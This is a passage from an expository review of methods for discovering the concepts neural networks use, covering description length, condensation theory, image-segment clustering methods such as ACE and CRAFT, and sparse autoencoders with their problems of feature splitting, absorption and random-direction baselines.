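Their experiment on handwritten digits compared autoencoders of different sizes that all rebuilt the images equally well. Small dictionaries with many active entries contained dots and fragments, and very large ones with few active entries contained whole digits, much like the training images. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits could share. People naturally describe digits by their strokes, and the method found these without being programmed to look for them.

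Description length also limits feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one concept with many narrower ones. Suppose "striped" and "animal" each apply to 10% of photographs, independently of each other. Replacing them with "striped animal", "striped object" and "plain animal" reduces the average number of active features from 0.2 to 0.19, so a preference for few active features always favours the split. But the split increases the number of bits needed to encode which features are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per photograph. If nine in ten striped things were animals and nine in ten animals were striped, the split would reduce this number to about 0.6, and a separate concept for striped animals would be worth having. This seems a sensible rule, because a combination that occurs often enough is usually worth naming.

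By this criterion, a concept is relevant if it helps reconstruct the activations, whether or not it affects anything the network does. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow the error to be measured by the network's predictions instead. Someone still has to choose the measure and decide how much error is acceptable.

### Condensation

A description can be as short as possible and still be unreadable. In an example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen at random, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. There are 16 equally likely outcomes, so four bits are enough to record one. A readable code uses one bit for the topic and one for each choice of word. But any way of matching the 16 outcomes to the 16 four-bit strings is equally short, and in almost all of the roughly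 21 trillion ways, no single bit means anything. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) makes the general point that information theory can describe what a representation preserves but not, for the most part, how it is organised.

Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with this by requiring that people can understand each feature separately, and that an explanation of several features is just their separate explanations added together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, scores a code by how easy it makes particular questions to answer rather than by how short it makes the whole record.

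In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. If two answers share some information, putting it in a notebook with both tags saves the clerk from fetching it twice when a visitor asks both questions. But if everything were in one notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every question.

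In Kirchner's example, the questions are what each of the three words is. The table gives the cost in bits of answering some of them under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with a scrambled four-bit code | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic notebook tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
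| A topic notebook tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The scrambled code is as good as any for a visitor who wants all three words, but wasteful for other visitors. Only the arrangement with a topic notebook for all three words is best for every visitor. In the third row, the notebook for word 1 has to repeat the topic because the clerk who looks up word 1 doesn't fetch the topic notebook. So a concept needs the right tags as well as the right content.

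In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The amount of text becomes entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to record a variable. For a set of questions A, the simple score is

Σ H(Y)

over all the notebooks Y that have a tag in A. This treats each notebook as something a clerk must be able to read by itself. But whoever fetches a notebook also fetches all those that have the same tags and more, so a book on fluid mechanics need not repeat the differential equations in a more general one. The conditioned score takes advantage of this:

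Σ H(Y | notebooks with all of Y's tags and more)

The conditioned score is never higher than the simple score, and neither can be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

A biased coin illustrates the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal probability, and each question is how one toss came out. One notebook records the bias, which takes 1 bit, and each toss has its own notebook. Recording a toss takes 1 bit by itself but only 0.469 bits once the bias is known. For a single toss, the simple score is therefore 2 and the conditioned score is 1.469, but the answer contains only 1 bit. This condensation isn't perfect because you can't work out the bias from one toss. You almost always can from ten tosses, and the conditioned score is then within 0.01 bits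 of the minimum. A perfect condensation requires that you can work out each concept from any single answer it contributes to, as you can work out the topic from any one word.

Eisenstat's main theorem is that good condensations of the same questions contain nearly the same concepts. In the perfect case, for any group of questions, the combined contents of all the notebooks tagged for the whole group in one system determine the combined contents of those in the other. In the example, word 1 and word 2 each reveal the topic. In any other perfect system, the two words share only the information in the notebooks tagged for both, so those notebooks must contain the topic. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the notebooks match one by one, since two systems can divide the same information differently between more general and more specific notebooks. The theory in *Natural Latents* (2025) has much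 the same aim, which is to establish when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's.

This is a good but partial reply to the objection about unreadable codes. Condensation separates the topic from the choice of words, which a short code may not do. But the contents of a notebook can still be scrambled, because the theory counts only how much text the clerk fetches, not how hard it is to understand. For example, if a notebook records which of 50 words came first, every numbering of the words is equally good under the theory.

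The theorem also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once. If each asked only one, a separate notebook for every question would be ideal, and shared concepts would be unnecessary. Demski admits that this assumption is hard to justify except by the results it leads to. The theorem also assumes that a good condensation exists, and one may not. Suppose the questions about a photograph are whether it is striped, whether it shows an animal and whether it is matched. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain 2 bits. But no two of them have any information in common, so a shared notebook would be wasteful when a visitor asks only one question. With separate notebooks, the three answers take 3 bits instead of 2. The theory therefore doesn't settle which two of these properties are basic.

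Nobody knows how often real data allow a good condensation. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) uses dice as an example, proves nothing about real images, and calls for less artificial examples. When the conditions hold only approximately, a concept in one system may correspond to a small group of concepts in the other. Pictures of ordinary scenes may not satisfy the conditions at all. For example, the overall shape of a tree and the shape of one branch are hard to separate if working out the tree's shape requires seeing the branch.

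The theory doesn't include a method for finding good concepts, but Kirchner has used its score to compare existing methods. On the opening words of children's stories, concepts from a sparse autoencoder scored better than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and both beat random directions. Principal component analysis scored better than the autoencoder when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first and only four yes-or-no concepts were allowed. It divided the words into broad groups, while the autoencoder used each concept for one particular word. Kirchner did not test the theorem's prediction that two high-scoring sets contain the same concepts.

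The most important assumption is that somebody has chosen the questions. Demski notes that dividing observations into separate variables already imposes a way of thinking about them. Kirchner asked about the word at each position. This worked for stories that begin "once upon a time" but not for random web passages, where no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Asking about grammatical units, such as the subject of a sentence, might have produced different concepts. Still, choosing questions can be easier than choosing concepts. A doctor may know what to ask about a knee X-ray, such as how severe the arthritis is and whether it will get worse, without knowing which signs in the image help answer those questions.

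## Finding concepts by grouping pieces of images

Much of the work on discovering visual concepts builds on ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) or tries to fix it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, by Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim, introduced ACE to measure the importance of concepts as TCAV does, but without requiring people to think of the concepts or collect pictures of them. ACE cuts up photographs from the network's own training data and groups similar pieces into concepts.

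The team set three requirements for a concept. *Meaningfulness* means that an example of the concept makes sense by itself and that different people see the same meaning in it, so a patch of stripes qualifies but a single pixel doesn't. *Coherency* means that the examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts. *Importance* means that the network can't predict the class correctly without the concept. The team notes that a person sorting the pieces by hand would satisfy the first two requirements perfectly, so the algorithm is a substitute that saves that labor.

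### How ACE works

To find out how a network recognises police vans, ACE goes through these steps:

1. Take 50 photographs labelled "police van".
2. Cut each one into 15 pieces, then cut the original again into 50 and again into 80. The cutting algorithm joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three scales are meant to capture objects, parts of objects and textures.
3. Resize each piece to fit the network's input, fill the space around it with grey, run it through the network and record the activation at a late layer.
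4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the clusters settle.
5. Keep the 40 pieces nearest to each centre. Then drop any cluster whose pieces come from only a few photographs, such as many bits of one lawn.
6. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score and rank the clusters.

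For police vans, the word "Police" on the side came out as important and the asphalt underneath did not.

Step 5 keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces produced from the 50 photographs, so ACE discards at least 86% of them. The test in step 6 is weaker than the third requirement, because TCAV measures whether slightly more of a concept raises the score, which doesn't show that the network needs the concept.

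### What the tests found

The team applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a standard network called Inception-V3. Thirty people answered odd-one-out questions, in which five images showed one concept and a sixth showed something else. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that ACE's concepts are coherent, but it doesn't show that they are better than the human ones. ACE had kept only the pieces closest to the centre of each group, which probably made the odd image easier to spot.

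In a second test, people recognized concepts more reliably than they agreed on names for them. They chose between four pieces of one concept and four random pieces from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, about 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

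The team tested how important the concepts were by adding and removing them in new photographs. The five most important concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the network's accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right.

The best argument for ACE is that it identified players' jerseys as the most important concept for the basketball class, ahead of the ball. The team checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. With TCAV, someone would have had to suspect that jerseys mattered before testing for them.

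Some of ACE's clusters were incoherent, though none of these ranked in the top five for any class. ACE also sometimes returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The network may treat these differently, or ACE may have split one useful concept into three.

### The human work that remains

With ACE, people don't have to choose the concepts or supply examples of them, but they still name and check the results. For example, somebody looked at a cluster of image pieces and named it "jersey". A language model can also do the naming. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled 3,103 image concepts for about $7, though such labels may be wrong.

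The method also depends on people in less obvious ways. Class labels determine which 50 photographs go in, and the similarity measure comes from a network trained on labelled photographs. The team chose which layer of that network to use after comparing several, because early layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. The team also chose the three scales and the number of clusters. Using class labels seems harmless when the aim is to explain a classifier for those same classes, since the labels already exist. The scales and the layer matter more because they affect which concepts the method can find.

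*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues that ACE's cutting algorithm ignores what the network has learned, so ACE explains regions of images rather than the network's internal concepts. The network was also trained on whole photographs, so it may respond oddly to a fragment surrounded by grey.

### From clusters to mixtures

Another weakness of clustering is that each piece can belong to only one concept. In the toy layer from the first section, the tightest two clusters are the animals (plain horse and zebra) and the shirts. Neither cluster captures "striped", even though the layer has a direction for it.

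Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, describe each piece as a mixture of concepts instead. They put the activations in a table *A*, with one row per piece, and look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

*A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ, with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

Each column of *W* is the direction of one concept, and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept a piece contains. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, minimises the squared error of the approximation. Because nothing is negative, concepts can only add to one another and never cancel out. The toy activations show what such mixtures look like, with (1, 4) as the direction for "horse", (4, 1) for "shirt" and (1, 1) for "striped":

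| Photograph | Activation | Mixture of three concepts | Mixture of two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain horse | (1, 4) | 1 horse | 1 horse |
| Zebra | (3, 6) | 1 horse + 2 striped | 1.4 horse + 0.4 shirt |
| Plain shirt | (4, 1) | 1 shirt | 1 shirt |
| Striped shirt | (6, 3) | 1 shirt + 2 striped | 0.4 horse + 1.4 shirt |

Both mixtures reproduce the activations exactly. A person would want the first, but the second uses fewer concepts and represents a zebra as a combination of a horse and part of a shirt. Real layers have many more numbers, which makes such accidents less likely, but Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their solution need not be unique. Repeated runs gave similar results in their experiments.

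CRAFT also changes the input by using square crops, which need no grey filling and which modern networks are often trained on. It selects the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their labels, so misclassified images are included. When a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

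If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In a test, 73 people chose the resulting sub-concept over the original as the better match for a crop about three quarters of the time. The sub-concepts also made odd-one-out questions slightly easier, but the difference was statistically significant only for participants without machine learning expertise.

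Fel and colleagues replace TCAV with a measure from statistics called the total Sobol index. They vary the amounts of all the concepts at random and watch the network's output, *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is

*S*ᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | amounts of all the other concepts) ] / Var(*Y*)

or the variation that remains, on average, when only concept *i* is free to change. This can detect concepts that work together. For the network that accepts only striped animals and plain objects, TCAV gave "striped" a score of 0.5, meaning no effect. But switching "striped" on or off always reverses the network's answer, so if one switches the two concepts at random, both "striped" and "animal" get the maximum index of 1.

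The most useful test is whether explanations help people predict what a network will do with new images. Fel and colleagues trained people on a network's answers, with or without explanations, and divided the accuracy of those who saw explanations by the accuracy of those who didn't. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped:

| Task | Best saliency map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
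| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a lot with the biased network, a little with the leaves, and not at all with the foxes, where people who saw discovered concepts did worse than people who saw none. The foxes were meant to represent complicated failures, the kind that most needs explaining.

A factorisation can also rebuild activations well and still lose information the classifier depends on. *FACE* (2025) therefore adds a requirement that the rebuilt activations lead to the same predictions as the originals.

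### Concepts as subspaces

A concept may need more than one direction. For instance, vertical and horizontal stripes could have separate directions in a layer, and "striped" would then be the plane containing both. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) represent concepts as subspaces, which generalize lines and planes to higher dimensions. Their method, HU-MCD, adapts an earlier one called MCD.

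HU-MCD cuts up 400 photographs per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It passes each piece through the classifier in a way that ignores the area outside the outline, so no grey filling is needed. It then groups the pieces so that the activations in each group lie close to one subspace. Any activation *φ* splits into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers:

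*φ* = *φ*₁ + … + *φ*ₖ + remainder

In the layer they use, the class score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, so it splits in the same way as the activation. The contributions always add up to the full score, even for meaningless subspaces, because the remainder absorbs whatever the subspaces miss. A smaller remainder share therefore means the subspaces are more complete, and measuring it requires no extra network.

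Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that people found recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |

ACE's 43% is far below the 99% in its original test. This task is harder because all five candidates come from one class and can be, for example, parts of the same van. The lower figure seems the better guide because users also have to tell a network's concepts apart, and this task is closer to that.

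HU-MCD also found a concept similar to the jerseys: human hands for the class "tailed frog", presumably because people hold the frogs up for the camera. People understood HU-MCD better than the other methods, but much of its advantage depends on human labelling. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had annotated. The outlines aren't labelled with names, and nobody has to draw new ones for each task.

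### Classifiers built from discovered concepts

ACE, CRAFT and HU-MCD explain a network without changing it. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) use discovered concepts to replace the network's last step, which turns the network into a concept bottleneck without concept labels. They ran CRAFT on an ImageNet network to get 3,000 concepts. For each image, their model scores how closely the activation aligns with every concept, sets all but the few highest scores to zero, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the remaining scores.

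On average, the model used 42 of the 3,000 concepts per image and was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the original network. About five concepts accounted for 95% of a typical prediction. An earlier bottleneck, whose concepts came from a language model, used more than 4,200 per image and reached 78.1%.

Using few concepts also limits leakage. When a bottleneck can use hundreds of concepts at once, even random directions classify images well, so high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. Schrodi and colleagues found that with only a few concepts active, accuracy dropped quickly for random directions but stayed high for the discovered ones.

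Whether people understand these concepts is less certain. Ten people with a background in machine learning compared 200 pairs of explanations and judged which was easier to follow. They preferred the new model's explanation in roughly two thirds of cases and the earlier bottleneck's in about 15%. This is a weaker test of understanding than asking people to predict what the model will do. Schrodi and colleagues also inspected 100 of the concepts and found that 12 mixed unrelated things. When they had GPT-4o name the concepts, they had to correct many of the names or write their own. It called one concept "ocean textures", for example, when the pictures looked more like a starry sky.

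De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, learn the concepts and the classifier together, treating each concept as a hidden yes-or-no variable. Training favors concepts that help rebuild the image and predict its class, and it pushes each concept to be active in roughly a preset share of images. They describe this activation target as promoting alignment with human understanding, but it only controls how often a concept appears. To find out whether people understood the concepts, they still had to ask 72 participants to spot intruders and suggest names.

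### Concepts that are not pieces of an image

ACE, CRAFT and HU-MCD all start by cutting images up, so they can only find concepts that are still recognizable in the separate pieces, which rules out symmetry. Suppose each half of a picture contains either a circle or a square, and the picture counts as symmetrical if the halves match. Each possible half then appears in one symmetrical picture and one asymmetrical picture. For example, a circle on the left can be paired with a circle or a square on the right. Clustering the halves produces "circle" and "square", which are equally common in symmetrical and asymmetrical pictures. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) distinguishes perceptual concepts, such as "tomato", which can apply to one thing, from relational concepts, such as "same", which need at least two.

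"Too few" is even harder to find because it depends on something absent. If a network rejects bags containing too few screws, ACE would cut the photographs into screws and bits of plastic, all of which could also have come from a full bag. If the screws came in a tray with slots, ACE might find "empty slot", which would work almost as well, but a loose bag has no gap to cut out. A piece large enough to contain the whole bag would help only if the network's similarity measure separated nine screws from ten. With TCAV, a user who suspects that the count matters can collect photographs of underfilled bags and test a concept that ACE's automated search would miss.

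This matters only to the extent that networks rely on how parts are arranged. The ACE team pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network still recognised more than 80% of these jumbled images for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Zebra skin, for example, is apparently enough for the network to recognise a zebra, wherever the skin appears in the image. A list of parts therefore explains a good deal for many ImageNet classes. Arrangement may matter for the classes that did badly, although the jumbled images also lacked the usual background.

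*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested a case where arrangement certainly matters. The researchers generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs is shifted inwards or outwards along the spine. They asked people which attributes a trained network used. Of those who saw concepts discovered by matrix factorisation, 46% correctly answered that leg position mattered, compared with 86% of those who saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score and 100% of those who saw animals gradually changing from one kind to the other. Over all five attributes, people who saw the discovered concepts were right 32% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%.

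The participants' comments help explain this. Many expected the method to highlight a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One expected only the legs and part of the spine to be highlighted, and complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Highlighting an animal can't distinguish its colour from its shape or the position of its legs. The discovered concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's score, so the method may have failed to find the leg position. Either way, the people who watched the animals change had no trouble, which suggests that the relation was easy to understand and that highlighted regions were a poor way to show it.

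The ACE team acknowledged from the start that their method covers only concepts that are groups of pixels. In a 2024 survey of computer vision, Lee and colleagues found that the field as a whole covered somewhat more, including properties of a whole image such as "sunny", but was still mostly limited to static attributes and neglected movement. Their example is a self-driving car that has to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a lorry, which is easier with several frames than with one.

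Some of these limits come from cutting up the images, not from automatic discovery itself. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) breaks down the activations of DINO, a vision model trained without labels, into a large dictionary of directions. Some of the concepts in this dictionary capture lighting or motion blur, which affect a whole photograph and have no outline to cut along.

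## Finding concepts by sparse decomposition of a network's activations

Large dictionaries of directions, such as the one for DINO, usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no outlines or class labels. Researchers now use SAEs mostly on language models. They adopted SAEs because it seemed impossible to interpret these models one neuron at a time, but several groups began to dispute that in late 2026.

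### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A neuron is a unit of a network that computes one number. The simplest way to look for concepts is to see which inputs give each neuron its highest numbers. In the toy layer from the first section, the first neuron's number is highest for the striped shirt (6), then the plain shirt (4) and the zebra (3), so it responds to both shirts and stripes. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

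Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) recalls two attempts to interpret them in 2023. When Anthropic studied a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on its rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

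The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction of its own instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

where *x* is an activation of *n* numbers, the *f*s are concept directions, and *m* is much larger than *n*. The *a*s are the strengths of the concepts, and most of them are zero for any one input. The toy layer does this on a small scale, with directions for "horse", "shirt" and "striped" in only two numbers. Directions that aren't perpendicular interfere with one another, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Under this hypothesis, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and the concepts can be found only by looking at combinations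 of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small second network that learns to break an activation down into a few directions and rebuild it from them. Its encoder computes how strongly each entry of the dictionary is active:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Here *W*ₑ is a table of learned weights, *b*ₑ is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions in those amounts:

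*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

where *b* is another list of constants. Each entry, with its direction *d*, is called a feature. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average over many activations of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

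For the toy layer, an encoder with three features could be

- horse = ReLU((second number − first number) / 3)
- shirt = ReLU((first number − second number) / 3)
- striped = ReLU((first number + second number − 5) / 2)

with the decoder directions (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 1) and no constants. The zebra's activation is (3, 6), so "horse" is 1, "striped" is 2, and "shirt" would be −1 but ReLU makes it 0. The decoder returns (1, 4) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 6), which is exactly right, and it rebuilds the other three photographs exactly too. Without ReLU, the −1 would remain and the result would be (−1, 5).

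Real encoders are learned from data rather than written by hand. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 73,728 features on a layer of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

### What the sparsity term prefers

Rebuilding the activations exactly isn't enough to determine the features. As the previous section showed, the zebra is also 1.4 horse plus 0.4 shirt. The sparsity term breaks the tie, provided that every direction has length 1. (Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.) With the toy directions rescaled to length 1, three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

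| Dictionary | Strengths for the zebra | Total for the zebra | Total for all four photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, shirt | 5.77 + 1.65 | 7.42 | 23.1 |
| Horse, shirt, striped | 4.12 + 2.83 | 6.95 | 22.1 |
| Plain horse, zebra, plain shirt, striped shirt | 6.71 | 6.71 | 21.7 |

If the dictionary has three entries and the decoder has no constants, the penalty favors the three directions a person would choose, since no other three reconstruct all four photographs with a lower total penalty. With a fourth entry, the dictionary with the lowest total penalty has a separate feature for each kind of photograph and no feature for "striped".

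The sparsity term favours concepts that are absent from most inputs, so that each input needs only a few. In *Position*, a paper defending SAEs, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) justify this in the usual way, by arguing that a dataset may span many concepts but a single sentence or image contains very few. This assumption is reasonable for "legal language" or "Golden Gate Bridge", which researchers have found with SAEs. It suits brightness less well, since every photograph has some. If there is room in the dictionary, the term also favours specific concepts over general ones.

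The penalty also always makes the reconstruction slightly too faint. If λ is 1 and one feature is active, the loss is lowest when that feature's strength is 0.5 too low. A common variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *K* largest strengths. But with *K* = 2, it would not favor describing the zebra as a striped horse over a horse with some shirt, because both descriptions use two features.

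A sparse autoencoder removes two of the four jobs that people do: choosing the concepts and supplying the examples. Someone still has to set the size of the dictionary and how sparse the feature activations should be. The features also come without names, although a language model can suggest some.

### Splitting and absorption

Features differ from human concepts in two well-known ways. One is the feature splitting described earlier, as when the larger dictionary replaced "striped" with "zebra" and "striped shirt". The other is absorption, in which the general feature remains but is inactive wherever a more specific one is active.

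Absorption also follows from the sparsity term. Suppose a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", both of length 1. Describing "short" with both features takes a total strength of 2. But if the feature for "short" points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself at a strength of 1.41. The sparsity term favors the lower total, so the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short" and on for other words that start with S. Someone who named the feature by looking at the words that activate it would see no sign of the exception.

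First letters make a good test of SAE features because nobody disputes the right answer. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared SAE features for the first letter of a word with a linear classifier trained on labelled words. The features varied widely in quality between SAEs, and none matched the classifier. In one case study, the feature that seemed to track a letter failed to fire, while a feature for something more specific carried the first-letter information that affected the model's output. Changing the SAE's settings reduced this problem, called absorption, but didn't eliminate it.

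*Tree SAE* (2026) describes how researchers count both splitting and absorption on this task. They use the F1 score, which combines how many of the words that activate a feature start with the letter and how many of the words that start with the letter activate the feature. A feature with an F1 above 0.4 counts as representing the letter. If adding another feature raises the F1 by more than 0.03, the concept counts as split. For example, suppose one feature covers exactly the words with a capital S, another covers exactly those with a small s, and the two groups are the same size. Each feature has an F1 of 0.67 and together they reach 1, so the concept is clearly split. A feature for "short" might cover only 1% of the words with S, which would raise the F1 by less than 0.01, too little to count as a split. Researchers look for absorption separately, among the words where the classifier detects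 the letter and the main features do not.

These counts need labels, so they can reveal absorption only in concepts that people already have. *Tree SAE* also uses a measure that needs no labels. This is the average similarity between each feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's, where 1 means identical. A high value suggests that several features carry the same information. In the toy layer, the average is 0.86 for the dictionary with "striped" and 0.98 for the one with four separate kinds.

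Absorption seems the more serious problem. A person can recombine "zebra" and "striped shirt" after reading both descriptions, but a feature labelled "deception" that doesn't activate on one kind of deception would give false reassurance.

### Tests with known answers and random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right directions when there are right directions to find. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers by adding up random directions from a list of 3,200, about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the correct average number active. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is

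FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

It is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions. One of these types came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common directions could occur up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four types then had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

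This artificial layer is harder to decompose than a real one in one respect. Its concepts interfere with each other more, because two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions but by only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma layer. Still, TopK's near-perfect score in the easier version shows that an SAE could do the task the other three failed at. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

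Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the team compared trained SAEs with versions they had partly prevented from learning. One version kept its random starting directions throughout training. Another kept its random encoder weights, which largely fixed the inputs that activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

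| Measure | Partly random versions | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is only partly random, because a direction at the limit has a component of 0.6, out of a length of 1, that training was free to choose. The results therefore don't prove that trained features are meaningless, but they do show, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, that good scores on these tests aren't proof that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

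### Comparisons with methods that use labels

If people already know which concept they want, simpler methods usually do better than SAEs. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025. In one of them, AxBench, Wu and colleagues generated texts that did or did not contain each of 500 concepts. Four simple methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including logistic regression (a basic linear classifier) on the model's activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Wu and colleagues also tried to make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated question. Prompting the model and training it further on suitable examples both worked better than strengthening the matching SAE feature.

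Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used the original activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE classifiers did no better. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), they did worse than plain logistic regression even when labels were scarce or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data, which are the conditions where a dictionary of ready-made concepts should help most.

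Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published its own negative results on practical tasks, announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes it mainly to the growing need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour, rather than to the comparisons with labelled methods.

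Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all come from the wrong kind of task, one where somebody specifies a concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. They argue that SAEs should do worse on these tasks because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from, and because language models have been trained extensively to follow instructions. Unlike a classifier trained on labels, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody specified.

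An "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher couldn't have named as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know beforehand that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can find this out by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on headlines and looking for the features that best predict clicks. One such SAE had features for protests, "how to" questions and economic inequality. Another, trained on speeches in the US Congress, had a feature for criticism of Congress's inaction, and researchers have used such features to look for differences between the two parties. Other researchers have used SAE-like methods to find out which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

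The distinction between discovering concepts and detecting known ones matters most for doing without human labels. Sparse decomposition works best for questions like the one about headlines, because researchers can check the answer on new headlines even if the feature doesn't correspond to anything inside the model. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the model itself works, because the feature must then be one the model uses, and the tests with random directions suggest that the usual scores can't establish this. The bias towards common concepts is a bigger problem for discovery than for detection, because people looking for unforeseen failures are often looking for something rare.

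### Whether a second network is needed

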